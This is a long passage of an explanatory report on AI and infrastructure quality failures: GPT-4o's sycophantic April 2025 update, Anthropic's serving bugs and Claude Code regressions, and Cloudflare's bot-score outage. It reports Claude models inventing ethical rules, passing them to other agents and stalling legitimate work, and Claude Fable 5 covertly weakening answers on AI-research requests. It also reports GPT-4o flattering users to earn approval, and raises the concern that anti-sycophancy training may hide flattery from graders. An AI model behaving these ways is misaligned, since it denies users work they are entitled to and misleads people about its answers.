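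In the A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version while OpenAI recorded their thumbs ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers and how they used the product. The version that became the April update, known internally as HH, did best. Four employees told the Times that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. But the test was not an independent check on the new reward, because both relied on user approval. OpenAI had just trained the model to earn thumbs-ups, so good ratings were to be expected whether or not the answers had become more useful.

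It is less clear why the release caused an outcry if the test users had liked the model. OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT evolves over time. Users may have enjoyed the compliments at first and become irritated as they were repeated. Alternatively, most users may have mildly preferred HH while a vocal minority hated it. OpenAI has not published data that would settle this.

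People don't always prefer more flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 participants made choices in economic tasks, some of them after talking to a chatbot. Participants found a deliberately more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the standard one. However, their choices affected what they earned, so they had a reason to want good advice, while someone chatting about a poem they've written may want something else.

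Expert testing was the only check that picked up the problem. Experienced staff talked to the model before launch, and some said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. According to three employees quoted in the Times, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests, but the employees' account suggests a more specific warning. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the A/B test results, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

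### Whether testers' impressions should block a launch

OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals, even when A/B tests look good. That policy would have prevented this failure. But the testers' unease about the update became public because they turned out to be right, so nobody outside the company knows how often testers have felt the same about updates that turned out fine.

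If OpenAI blocked every update that testers disliked, the number of needless delays would depend on how often testers object to sound updates. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of updates have a serious behavioural fault, and that testers object to 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. Of 100 updates, they would correctly object to 4 and wrongly object to 19, so only 17% of their objections would be justified. But OpenAI made only five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. At that pace, there would be about one needless delay a year, which seems acceptable for a product with hundreds of millions of users. Needless delays would be more frequent now, because OpenAI changes ChatGPT's style more often. Its release notes list five such changes between January and May 2026.

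A company could also respond to an objection by running another test before deciding. The tone team's complaint, that HH validated users with over-the-top language, was specific enough to measure. A few days of testing with one of the published methods could have supported the complaint or given OpenAI a reason to discount it. A veto would then be necessary only for impressions that nobody can turn into a test. OpenAI's commitment doesn't specify how many testers must object, or how strongly.

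### What OpenAI promised and what outsiders can check

OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes together with their known limitations.

OpenAI now has tests for sycophancy. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for the model that replaced GPT-4o that August, reports scores on conversations resembling real use, where lower is better. GPT-4o scored 0.145, the standard GPT-5 model 0.052, and the version that reasons before answering 0.040. In early A/B tests, the standard GPT-5 model gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paid users.

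These figures need some caution because OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5. If the same grader produced the reward and the test results, the model may have learned to avoid the flattery the grader detects while keeping subtler forms. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted by Goldman, had warned that training against sycophancy might only teach a model to avoid it "when it'll be obvious". The A/B figures are stronger evidence because they come from real conversations, but OpenAI called them preliminary.

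OpenAI has partly kept its promise about announcements. Its release notes now describe changes of tone more concretely. In March 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that it was reducing teasers such as "You'll never believe…" But none of the notes for the five style changes of early 2026 lists any known limitations in the model's behaviour. Because the notes cover only what OpenAI released, they also cannot show whether it has ever blocked a launch over behaviour. They do record that in June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to a smaller model, o4-mini, after less than a week because automated monitoring had found an increase in content flags.

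Independent evidence on GPT-5 is encouraging but narrower. In October 2025, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared it with GPT-4o and found it better at detecting mental health issues, though it could miss harmful patterns in long conversations. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard messages to 54 models from eight companies and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time. A newer model can still be more sycophantic than the one it replaces. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, reports that the average sycophancy score rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in generation 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in generation 3.0.

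Outside tests may also miss what ordinary users experience, because researchers often use the API, which lets other programs send requests to a model, instead of the chat product. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares answers to the same 1,000 prompts through both and finds that the amount of sycophancy differs between them.

### Users object to losing GPT-4o

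When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT with no transition period, and many users protested. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit user who wrote that "4o wasn't just a tool for me" and said it had helped them through anxiety and depression. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) recorded Altman's promise of "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

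*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyses 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to the model, such as companionship. Other posts made practical complaints, some from people who had built their work around GPT-4o's behaviour and lost access to the model overnight. The posts come from people who cared enough to campaign, so the 27% figure doesn't describe ChatGPT users in general.

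The protest made user approval even harder to interpret. In April, vocal users had complained that GPT-4o was too flattering, and in August vocal users complained that its less flattering successor was cold. OpenAI then made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" and said that internal tests had found no rise in sycophancy, but its announcement, quoted in the forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, gave no figures. Commercial pressure also continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

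OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, after 15 days' notice. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The share among people who could choose it was probably higher, since OpenAI had restored it only for paying users. In May 2026, the company announced the retirement of two other models, with 30 days' notice for one and 90 for the other.

Software developers can often keep using a fixed, dated copy of a model through the API after it leaves ChatGPT. But the newest dated copy of GPT-4o is from November 2024, before the spring 2025 updates, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). Users who preferred the later version cannot return to it through the API, and researchers have no fixed copy to repeat OpenAI's tests on.

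## Claude's quality losses in 2025 and 2026

An unchanged model can start giving worse answers if its developer changes the software around it. This happened twice with Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. In August and September 2025, three bugs in the serving software degraded some of Claude's answers. In March and April 2026, three changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, made it perform worse. Both times, users noticed the problem before Anthropic's tests detected it.

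### Misrouted requests and stray Thai characters

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers reach it through Anthropic's API or through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the main source on that summer's bugs, the company aims for equal quality on every platform.

On 5 August 2025, Anthropic's software began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, which were configured for an upcoming feature that would let the model read a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. Those servers gave poorer answers to short requests, and Anthropic does not explain why. The error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, and unintentionally sent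 many more short requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted.

On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to its TPU servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so the answer to an English question might include a Thai greeting, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The corruption affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes an early notice from Anthropic about a problem with Opus 4.1 that lasted 56.5 hours, until the company withdrew a new version of its serving software. The dates match those of the corruption. If this was the same fault, Sonnet 4 still had it for five days after Anthropic reversed it for Opus 4.1.

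The remaining bug started the same week, with a change to the code that chooses tokens. It affected the small model Haiku 3.5 and probably Opus 3. Anthropic could never reproduce it on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too.

Neither TPU bug affected people who used Claude through Amazon or Google. The routing error did, but it peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. A company that tested Sonnet 4 through Amazon in late August would probably have found nothing wrong, while Anthropic's direct customers were getting noticeably worse answers from a model with the same name.

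### How the software chooses a token

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the serving software converts the scores into probabilities. If s(i) is the score of token i and T is a setting called the temperature, the probability is:

p(i) = exp(s(i) / T) / Σ exp(s(j) / T)

The sum runs over all tokens j. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. Lowering the temperature shifts probability towards the most likely token, and at zero the software always picks it.

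Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is", the temperature is 1, and the vocabulary has only four tokens.

| Token | Score | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 5 | 83.9% | 83.9% |
| located | 3 | 11.4% | 95.3% |
| a | 2 | 4.2% | 99.4% |
| banana | 0 | 0.6% | 100% |

A full vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, and the unsuitable ones could add up to a real chance of nonsense. Top-p sampling removes them. The software adds up the tokens' probabilities, starting with the most likely, until the total reaches a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999 at Anthropic. It ignores the remaining tokens. A threshold of 0.99 excludes "banana".

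This requires sorting the probabilities, which is awkward because Claude's models are too large for one chip and the calculation runs on tens of them. Anthropic therefore used approximate top-k, a shortcut that quickly finds the k most probable tokens but can make mistakes near the bottom of the list. Those mistakes hardly matter because the tokens there are rarely chosen, but losing the top token is much more serious. Without "Paris", the software would usually choose "located", and the answer would continue in fluent English with no error code.

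### A rounding mismatch and the bug behind it

In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers discovered that their TPU implementation sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. They added a workaround for that case, and in August 2025 they traced the fault to rounding.

Anthropic computed token probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. Between 2 and 4, bf16 can represent only multiples of 1/64, or 0.015625. Two tokens with scores of 3.141 and 3.148 would tie, because both scores round to 3.140625. The 32-bit format fp32 has steps about 65,000 times finer, so the two scores would stay different.

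The compiler, which translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chip, had moved some steps of the calculation to fp32 because the TPU's vector processor works in that format. Different steps could then identify different tokens as the most probable. For example, one step might find that the highest score is 3.148 in fp32 and pass it on as a cut-off. If the next step reads the scores in bf16, the best token's score becomes 3.140625, which is below the cut-off, so the step discards that token. Anthropic describes a mismatch of this kind but does not specify which steps were involved.

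On 26 August 2025, engineers deployed a rewrite of the sampling code that fixed the mismatch, and removed the December workaround because the problem it dealt with was gone. The workaround had accidentally been hiding a separate bug in approximate top-k. For certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together), this bug produced completely wrong results and could lose the top token. With the workaround removed, top tokens began to disappear again.

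The engineers understood the rounding fault but wrongly assumed that the workaround had no other effect. They might have found the mistake by running the code with and without the workaround on the same inputs and comparing the chosen tokens. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, criticised the apparent absence of unit tests, which are small automatic checks of individual pieces of code. A test that top-k always returns the true top token would have been easy to write. It might still have passed, because the bug came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on.

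Anthropic has since switched to exact top-k, which turned out to be much less of a burden on speed than it used to be.

### How a rare fault reaches many users

A fault in 0.8% of requests sounds minor, but people send many requests. If each request independently has a probability q of hitting the fault, a user who sends n requests meets it at least once with probability:

1 − (1 − q)^n

For 45 requests at 0.8%, this gives 1 − 0.992^45, or about 30%.

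| Requests sent | Users who meet the fault at least once |
|---|---|
| 10 | 8% |
| 45 | 30% |
| 100 | 55% |
| 300 | 91% |

The real requests weren't independent because Anthropic's routing is "sticky". Once a wrong server had answered a user, it was likely to answer the follow-up questions too. Sticky routing exposes fewer users to the fault but gives those users more bad answers. Suppose each user's 45 requests come from three conversations of 15, and each conversation stays on one server. The share of users who meet the fault falls from 30% to 1 − 0.992^3, or 2.4%, but each of them gets at least 15 bad answers in a row, compared with typically just one under independent routing.

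Stickiness also helps explain why public complaints were so contradictory. A few people would have found Claude suddenly much worse, while most people doing similar work saw nothing wrong.

Anthropic reports that about 30% of the Claude Code users who made requests during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. The 30% in the table matches this only by coincidence, because the table assumes a constant error rate of 0.8% and uses 45 requests as an example. Anthropic counted actual users over a period in which the error rate rose as high as 16%.

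### Why the tests of 2025 missed the bugs

Before a change goes live, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, checks some answers by hand and tries the change on a small group. None of these checks caught the three bugs. Anthropic admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, whose scores vary by chance from run to run. If a 500-question benchmark had gone through the faulty router at its initial error rate, about four questions would have reached the wrong servers. Even if the error had made the model fail all four, the score would have dropped by less than one percentage point.

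Anthropic also observes that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A coding model that makes a syntax error may correct it after the program fails and still pass the benchmark. A pass-or-fail score doesn't measure the user's longer wait or the cost of the extra tokens.

Sensible privacy rules slowed the investigation. They limit when Anthropic's engineers can read users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, so engineers often couldn't see the answers people were complaining about. But the rules don't explain every delay. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the load-balancing change it had made that day, though it could have compared the dates without reading anyone's conversations.

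On 16 June 2026, around 10% of requests to several Claude models began to return errors. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) dates the start to 17:23 UTC, and the company posted its first public notice at 17:29. The incident lasted about two hours. The misrouting of 2025 affected a larger share of Sonnet 4 requests at its worst, but the servers returned answers instead of errors, and Anthropic did not deploy a fix until 30 days after the bug began.

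Todd Underwood, by then head of reliability at Anthropic, apologised for what he called a "rough summer". His earlier remarks about quality problems came from his years at Google, but his observation that people outside a company often detect its model failures first now applied to Anthropic.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code reads, edits and runs code for developers, often taking many steps without intervention. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traced that spring's complaints to three changes in the product. The company found that the API and the software that runs the models were working normally.

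The longest-lasting change was a deliberate one to effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before it acts. Opus 4.6, the leading Claude model that February, had launched with high effort as the default, and it sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default to medium. In its tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results with much shorter waits. Anthropic displayed notices telling users they could switch back, but most kept the default. After further complaints, the company reversed the change on 7 April, 34 days later, and called it the wrong tradeoff.

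On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to improve efficiency, but a bug in it made Claude lose track of its own reasoning. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

The last change came on 16 April, together with the new model Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length. Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between actions and normally 100 words in a final answer. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During its investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April. The drop could be chance, since it appeared in only one of several evaluations, but this is less likely because both models showed it. The extra length may also have been useful, since Anthropic says Opus 4.7's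 wordiness makes it better at hard problems.

### The caching bug turn by turn

Each time a developer sends a message, Claude Code sends the model the whole conversation so far, including the model's earlier reasoning. Processing it all again would be slow and expensive, so Anthropic's servers cache a processed copy for a while. If the developer stops for long enough, the servers delete the copy to make room and have to process the whole conversation again when the next message arrives.

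Anthropic wanted to make that next message cheaper. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to drop the old reasoning once, keep only the latest block, and then resume saving reasoning as usual. Because of the bug, it kept dropping the old reasoning on every later turn.

Suppose a developer works for five turns, takes a lunch break and comes back for turn 6. The program behaves as intended on that turn. The table shows what happens to the reasoning produced after the break.

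| Turn | Reasoning since lunch, as designed | Reasoning since lunch, with the bug |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Turn 6 | Turn 6 |
| 8 | Turns 6 and 7 | Turn 7 only |
| 9 | Turns 6, 7 and 8 | Turn 8 only |

The record still showed what the model had done, but most of its reasons were gone. For example, the model might decide on turn 6 not to edit a file because other code depends on it, then edit the file on turn 8 because that reasoning had been lost. If the developer sent a follow-up message while Claude was using a tool, the program counted it as a new turn and deleted even the reasoning behind the current task. Users described Claude as forgetful and repetitive, and said it chose odd tools.

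The bug probably also cost users money. A cached copy only helps if the next request begins with the same text, and deleting reasoning from the conversation changes that text. Anthropic believes the resulting cache misses caused some people to reach their usage limits sooner than expected.

The faulty code passed human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which ordinary automated tests are unlikely to include. Two unrelated changes made it harder to find. An internal experiment with message queuing complicated attempts to reproduce it. A change in how Claude Code displays reasoning also hid it in most command-line sessions, as the December workaround had hidden a different fault, so engineers missed it even when they tested the version that customers had. Anthropic took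 more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

Anthropic later had Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 review the faulty code, together with the other code needed to understand it. Only Opus 4.7 found the bug. This is encouraging, but the engineers already knew that the code was faulty. The result doesn't show how often Opus 4.7 would raise false alarms about sound code, which matters to a team that reviews changes every day.

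### Whether the promises of 2025 would have helped

After the bugs of 2025, Anthropic said it would introduce evaluations that better distinguish working software from broken software, run quality evaluations continuously on the systems customers use, and build tools for investigating users' reports while preserving their privacy. These measures were a reasonable response to bugs in how the models were served, but they would have done much less about the faults of 2026.

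Anthropic's tests had shown that the lower effort setting caused a small loss of quality, and the company accepted it, so better evaluations would not have stopped the change. Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind. A more sensitive test might have shown a larger loss, but the company would still have had to weigh it against the shorter waits.

Continuous evaluations would have caught the caching bug only if they had run through Claude Code and included a pause of more than an hour. Evaluations that sent questions directly to the API would have missed it, because the API was processing Claude Code's requests as specified. The 2025 promise concerned errors like the load-balancing one, and Anthropic does not mention running any evaluation with a long pause.

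The brevity instruction is the only case where the 2025 promise should have worked. Anthropic detected the loss when it finally ran a broader set of evaluations. The company had either not built that set by April 2026 or not used it on changes to the system prompt.

Anthropic started investigating sooner the second time. In 2025 it opened an investigation in late August, about three weeks after the first bug, while in 2026 it began in early March, within days of the first change. But as in 2025, it had trouble distinguishing the complaints from ordinary user feedback.

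The new promises fit the new faults more closely. Anthropic will run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and more of its staff will use the same version as the public. Changes that could reduce the quality of answers will have a waiting period and go out gradually. But engineers who tested the public version also missed the caching bug, so using that version more widely may not be enough. The waiting period applies only if someone recognises that a change could affect quality, and the team saw the caching change as an efficiency improvement.

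### Complaints and how Anthropic answered them

In early April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, published an analysis of her team's work with Claude Code. It covered 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*. Laurenzo concluded that Claude had stopped reading widely before changing code and now edited first. Her team also used a script to detect when Claude gave up early, dodged responsibility or asked for needless permission. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reports that these cases rose from none in early March to about ten a day.

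Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on 6 April in *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates*, a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News. He thanked her for the analysis but thought it misread some of the data. He said Claude Code had hidden the model's reasoning since February without reducing it, so the saved logs would seem to contain less reasoning. He defended medium effort as a "sweet spot" for most users, but Anthropic abandoned it as the default the next day. He did not mention the caching bug, which was then 11 days old and would last another four.

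His caution about the data was partly justified, because the logs came from one team and, as a commenter pointed out, Claude had written the analysis. But the display change did not hide the model's actions, which showed it reading less code and stopping early more often. InfoQ judges that the symptoms closely match the causes Anthropic later found.

The timing matches less well. Laurenzo's analysis estimated that reasoning had fallen by about two thirds by late February, before any of the three changes. Some of that fall may have come from the hidden logs, and some from adaptive thinking, a feature introduced on 9 February that lets the model decide how long to reason. One user in the *Issue* thread had kept the effort on high since the launch of Opus 4.6 and still noticed a decline. He reported that turning adaptive thinking off brought back what felt like the old quality, though it used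 up his tokens 40% faster. This is one person's impression, but the lower default can't explain the decline he noticed, because his effort was set to high. Anthropic's postmortem does not discuss adaptive thinking as a possible cause.

Other users in the thread had noticed no decline, including several who broke their work into small, well-defined tasks. Another user compared his messages from the past week with those from the three weeks before and found that he was swearing at Claude twice as often. He wrote that either the model had got worse or he had become less patient.

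One commenter cited an independent tracker that showed no problem. The tracker gives Claude Code a set of programming tasks every day, and its developers created it because of Anthropic's 2025 postmortem, according to FeedBagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*. It could easily have missed these faults, because a benchmark task is unlikely to pause for an hour halfway through and small daily samples rarely reveal a drop of a few per cent.

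Many users felt that Anthropic had not believed them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that the company initially implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Muratcan Koylan, an engineer at Sully.ai, accused the Claude Code team and its supporters of "gaslighting anyone who raises concerns". In Anthropic's defence, it had announced the new effort setting in the product and in its list of changes, and it eventually published a detailed explanation. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded that the complaints had been "grounded in real problems". During the 2025 episode, he had written that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. If most are unfounded, a company has some reason to be sceptical, but its scepticism will also slow its response when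 users are right.

Some of the evidence cited against Claude was weak. Nolan quotes figures from the security company Veracode, which found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. These are small differences between models, so they are little evidence of whether Claude Code got worse that spring. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said that his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality. The team tracked defects, security issues and task completion rates, but Nolan does not report how it turned these into a single percentage.

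### The limits of a company's account of itself

Only Anthropic has the logs, the code and the release history, so outsiders cannot check most of what it says about either episode, but they can compare its statements. On 9 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) said that the routing error had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests and that the company had resolved it. The postmortem eight days later gave the peak of 16% and said that the fix had not fully reached Anthropic's own platform until 16 September. The later account is less flattering to Anthropic, and it is more reliable because the company had investigated further by then.

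Anthropic's motive is harder to establish. In 2025 it said that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load, but in 2026 many users suspected that it was saving computing power. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, describes recent outages and tighter usage limits at peak hours, and Anthropic told Nolan that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure. Medium effort and the caching change would both have saved computing power if they had worked as planned. They would also have shortened waits and made customers' usage allowances last longer, as Anthropic said. The changes are consistent with either motive or both, and Anthropic has published nothing that would show how much each one counted.

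The 2026 postmortem also leaves out some complaints. InfoQ reports that Claude Code passes certain tasks to the cheaper Haiku model, and that users can see this only in detailed logs. A person watching may notice a poor result and correct it, but in an automated process the mistake can go unnoticed for several tasks. Another user claimed that the brevity instructions were still in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. InfoQ treats this as confirmed, but a single user's account is weak evidence.

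### Deliberate limits and the complaints of November 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. When the model detected a request related to developing advanced AI, such as building systems to train large models, it deliberately gave weaker answers without telling the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic had disclosed this in a paragraph of a 319-page document and expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The effect is negligible for most people, but AI researchers could get bad answers repeatedly, with no way to tell a deliberate limit from a bug or an ordinary mistake.

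After researchers protested, Anthropic apologised within about a day and agreed to make the limits visible. In the statement that Willison quotes, the company said that visible safeguards take longer to build because users can probe them for weaknesses, and that an invisible one could ship sooner and affect fewer harmless requests. Flagged requests would now go to the older Opus 4.8, with a notice each time.

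The promise of 2025 concerned demand and server load, so the June policy did not break it. The policy is harder to reconcile with the postmortem of April 2026, in which Anthropic wrote, "We never intentionally degrade our models." Anthropic might reply that restricting a few requests for safety doesn't degrade the model. Even so, the policy gave users a reason to doubt the company the next time Claude's answers disappointed them.

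*One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) quotes Pietro Schirano, a developer who claimed that Claude models "try to sabotage the work at every stage" of machine-learning research. Anthropic's spokesperson Edwin Wee Arbus denied that the company degrades such answers when it serves them, but said it had limited some AI research skills when training a newer model, Fable 5.2. Part of what users noticed may therefore have been a real and intended weakness.

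Arbus attributed other cases to "overcaution". According to RBC-Ukraine's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила* (2026), he meant that during long tasks the model can stick too rigidly to rules it has made up for itself, and that this also happens in Anthropic's own work. The founder of a dating company had published logs in which, he said, Claude invented an ethical rule and passed it on to other agents. Such logs can show what the model did, but they are less useful for showing why, and asking the model afterwards doesn't help much either. Drew Breunig, another company founder, pointed out that Claude almost always apologises after a session goes badly, even if its decision was right.

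## A bad file in Cloudflare's bot detector

Anthropic's serving bugs produced answers that looked normal, so error monitoring missed them. On 18 November 2025, a faulty data file at the internet company Cloudflare reached two versions of the same software and caused both a visible failure and a silent one. The newer version crashed and returned error pages, while the older one kept running and gave every visitor the same meaningless score.

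Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors, storing copies of pages and filtering out attacks. About 20% of websites use it, according to an industry estimate cited in IBTimes Australia's *Cloudflare Down?* (2026). Its outage on November 18, 2025 disrupted ChatGPT, Claude, Spotify, Uber and Zoom, among others, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare takes down half the internet*. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, explained the cause that evening in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (2025).

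### What the model and its feature file do

Many requests to websites come from bots, programs that fetch pages automatically. Some are useful, such as those that search engines run, but others copy content or try stolen passwords. Cloudflare's Bot Management product helps site owners tell bots from people. According to Cloudflare's documentation page *Bot scores*, a machine-learning model examines each request's headers (technical details sent by the browser), its session and other browser signals. The model estimates the probability that a human sent the request and converts this into a score from 1, almost certainly a bot, to 99, almost certainly a person. Cloudflare labels scores from 2 to 29 "likely automated". Site owners then write their own rules, such as blocking every request that scores below 30.

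A feature file lists the traits, called features, that the model uses. Bot operators change tactics quickly, so Cloudflare generated a new feature file every five minutes and sent it to every machine in its network.

### From a permission change to an oversized file

A program built the file by querying a ClickHouse system that spreads its data over many machines. Users normally query a database called "default", which presents the data from all the machines as single tables. A second database, "r0", contains the underlying tables on each machine. Users could already reach r0 indirectly, but when they asked for a list of columns, they saw only those in default.

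At 11:05 UTC on 18 November, engineers began giving users explicit access to r0. This was a sensible security measure because it let the database check each query against the permissions of the user who made it. But the program that built the feature file looked up a table's columns without specifying a database. Its query now returned the columns from default and the matching ones from r0, and the program wrote them all into the file as features.

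The software that read the file reserved memory in advance for at most 200 features, well above the roughly 60 that the model used. The bad file exceeded that limit. Prince's figures don't quite fit together, because he writes that the number of rows "more than" doubled, but 60 would have to more than triple to pass 200. Perhaps the file normally listed more features than the model used.

### Two proxies, one bad file

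Cloudflare's core proxy handles each request and applies the customer's rules. In November 2025 the company was moving customers from an old version, FL, to a new one, FL2, for reasons unrelated to the bad file.

FL2 checked the number of features and correctly found too many. But its code handled the result with `unwrap()`, which in the programming language Rust stops the program if the result is an error. The proxy crashed, and visitors got a page with a 5xx code, which indicates a server error.

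FL failed to calculate bot scores and gave all traffic a score of zero, without returning errors. In Cloudflare's documentation, zero means that Bot Management did not evaluate the request, so it isn't evidence of a bot. But a rule that blocks scores below 30 also blocks zero. On 18 November, a shop with such a rule would have turned away every visitor, even a regular customer who usually scores 85. A rule that blocked scores from 1 to 29 would have let everyone in, including the bots. Sites whose rules did not use the score were not affected.

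Site owners could easily overlook the special meaning of a zero score. Cloudflare's reference page for the field they use in their rules, *cf.bot_management.score*, describes a range of 1 to 99 in which low scores indicate bots, and doesn't mention zero.

Engineers would almost certainly have found the crash sooner than the zero scores if each failure had occurred alone. An automated test detected the crash at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors on customer traffic. ThousandEyes (2025), a company that monitors networks from outside, also recorded server errors from about 11:30. Error codes would not have revealed the zeros, because the rules were meant to block low-scoring requests. Cloudflare could have noticed that every score was the same, but only if someone had set up monitoring for that. Otherwise, it would have relied on site owners to notice a fall in visitors or hear complaints.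 Prince's timeline has no entry for when anyone discovered the zeros, and he doesn't estimate how many people they kept out.

But the silent failure did less damage per hour. If a crash took every site offline for three hours, and zero scores shut out visitors only at the 10% of sites that block low scores, the zeros would have to last 30 hours to do as much harm. Large shops would probably complain well before then, but Anthropic took 30 days to deploy a fix for its misrouting bug. On 18 November, the crash also shortened the silent failure, because engineers replaced the file to stop the errors, which also restored the scores.

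### Why engineers suspected an attack

Engineers were updating the database cluster gradually. The query ran every five minutes and produced a bad file only when it ran on a part of the cluster that had the new permissions. The network therefore failed, recovered and failed again, which is unusual for an internal fault and looked more like an attack that came in waves.

Cloudflare's status page also went down, by coincidence. The company hosts it outside its own network, so some engineers thought an attacker was targeting both. In the internal chat, staff worried about Aisuru, the source of a recent series of attacks that flooded sites with traffic. Once the whole cluster had the new permissions, every file was bad and the errors became constant.

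Cloudflare made the database change gradually, which would normally have limited the damage from a mistake. But each file that resulted from the change went to the entire network at once, so the slow rollout gave little protection. It also made the fault harder to diagnose.

### How Cloudflare recovered

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers deploy the permission change |
| 11:28 | First errors appear on customer traffic |
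| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 11:35 | Engineers open an incident call |
| 13:05 | Engineers switch two internal services to the old proxy |
| 13:37 | Engineers are confident that the feature file is the trigger |
| 14:24 | They stop new feature files and successfully test an old one |
| 14:30 | A good file is in place worldwide and most services work |
| 17:06 | All services are back to normal |

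Cloudflare detected the failure in three minutes but took over two hours to identify its cause. At first the team concentrated on Workers KV, a storage service that many other Cloudflare products rely on. Limiting its traffic didn't help, because its errors came from the failed proxy in front of it. At 13:05 engineers switched it to the old proxy, which did help. The old proxy had the same bad file but still passed requests on, and engineers accepted the silent failure to keep the storage service running.

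Engineers needed another 47 minutes to stop the bad files. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan published a month later, attributes the slow recovery partly to the company's own security systems, which kept staff from the tools they needed. Customers also had trouble logging in to their control panel, because the login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for telling humans from bots, which was down too.

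Engineers stopped the generation and distribution of new files, then put an earlier file into the distribution queue and forced the proxy to restart. The order mattered because, if the generator had still been running, a bad file could have replaced the good one within five minutes. The engineers then had to restart other services that were still in a bad state. As traffic returned, a backlog of login attempts overloaded the control panel from 14:40 to 15:30.

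Accounts of the outage's length differ. Prince gives the start as 11:20 in his text and 11:28 in his timeline; with either start time, the main disruption lasted about three hours. The December plan gives "approximately two hours and ten minutes" without explaining the difference. The Pragmatic Engineer's figure of six hours roughly matches the time until every service had recovered.

### Whether to stop, use a default or keep the old file

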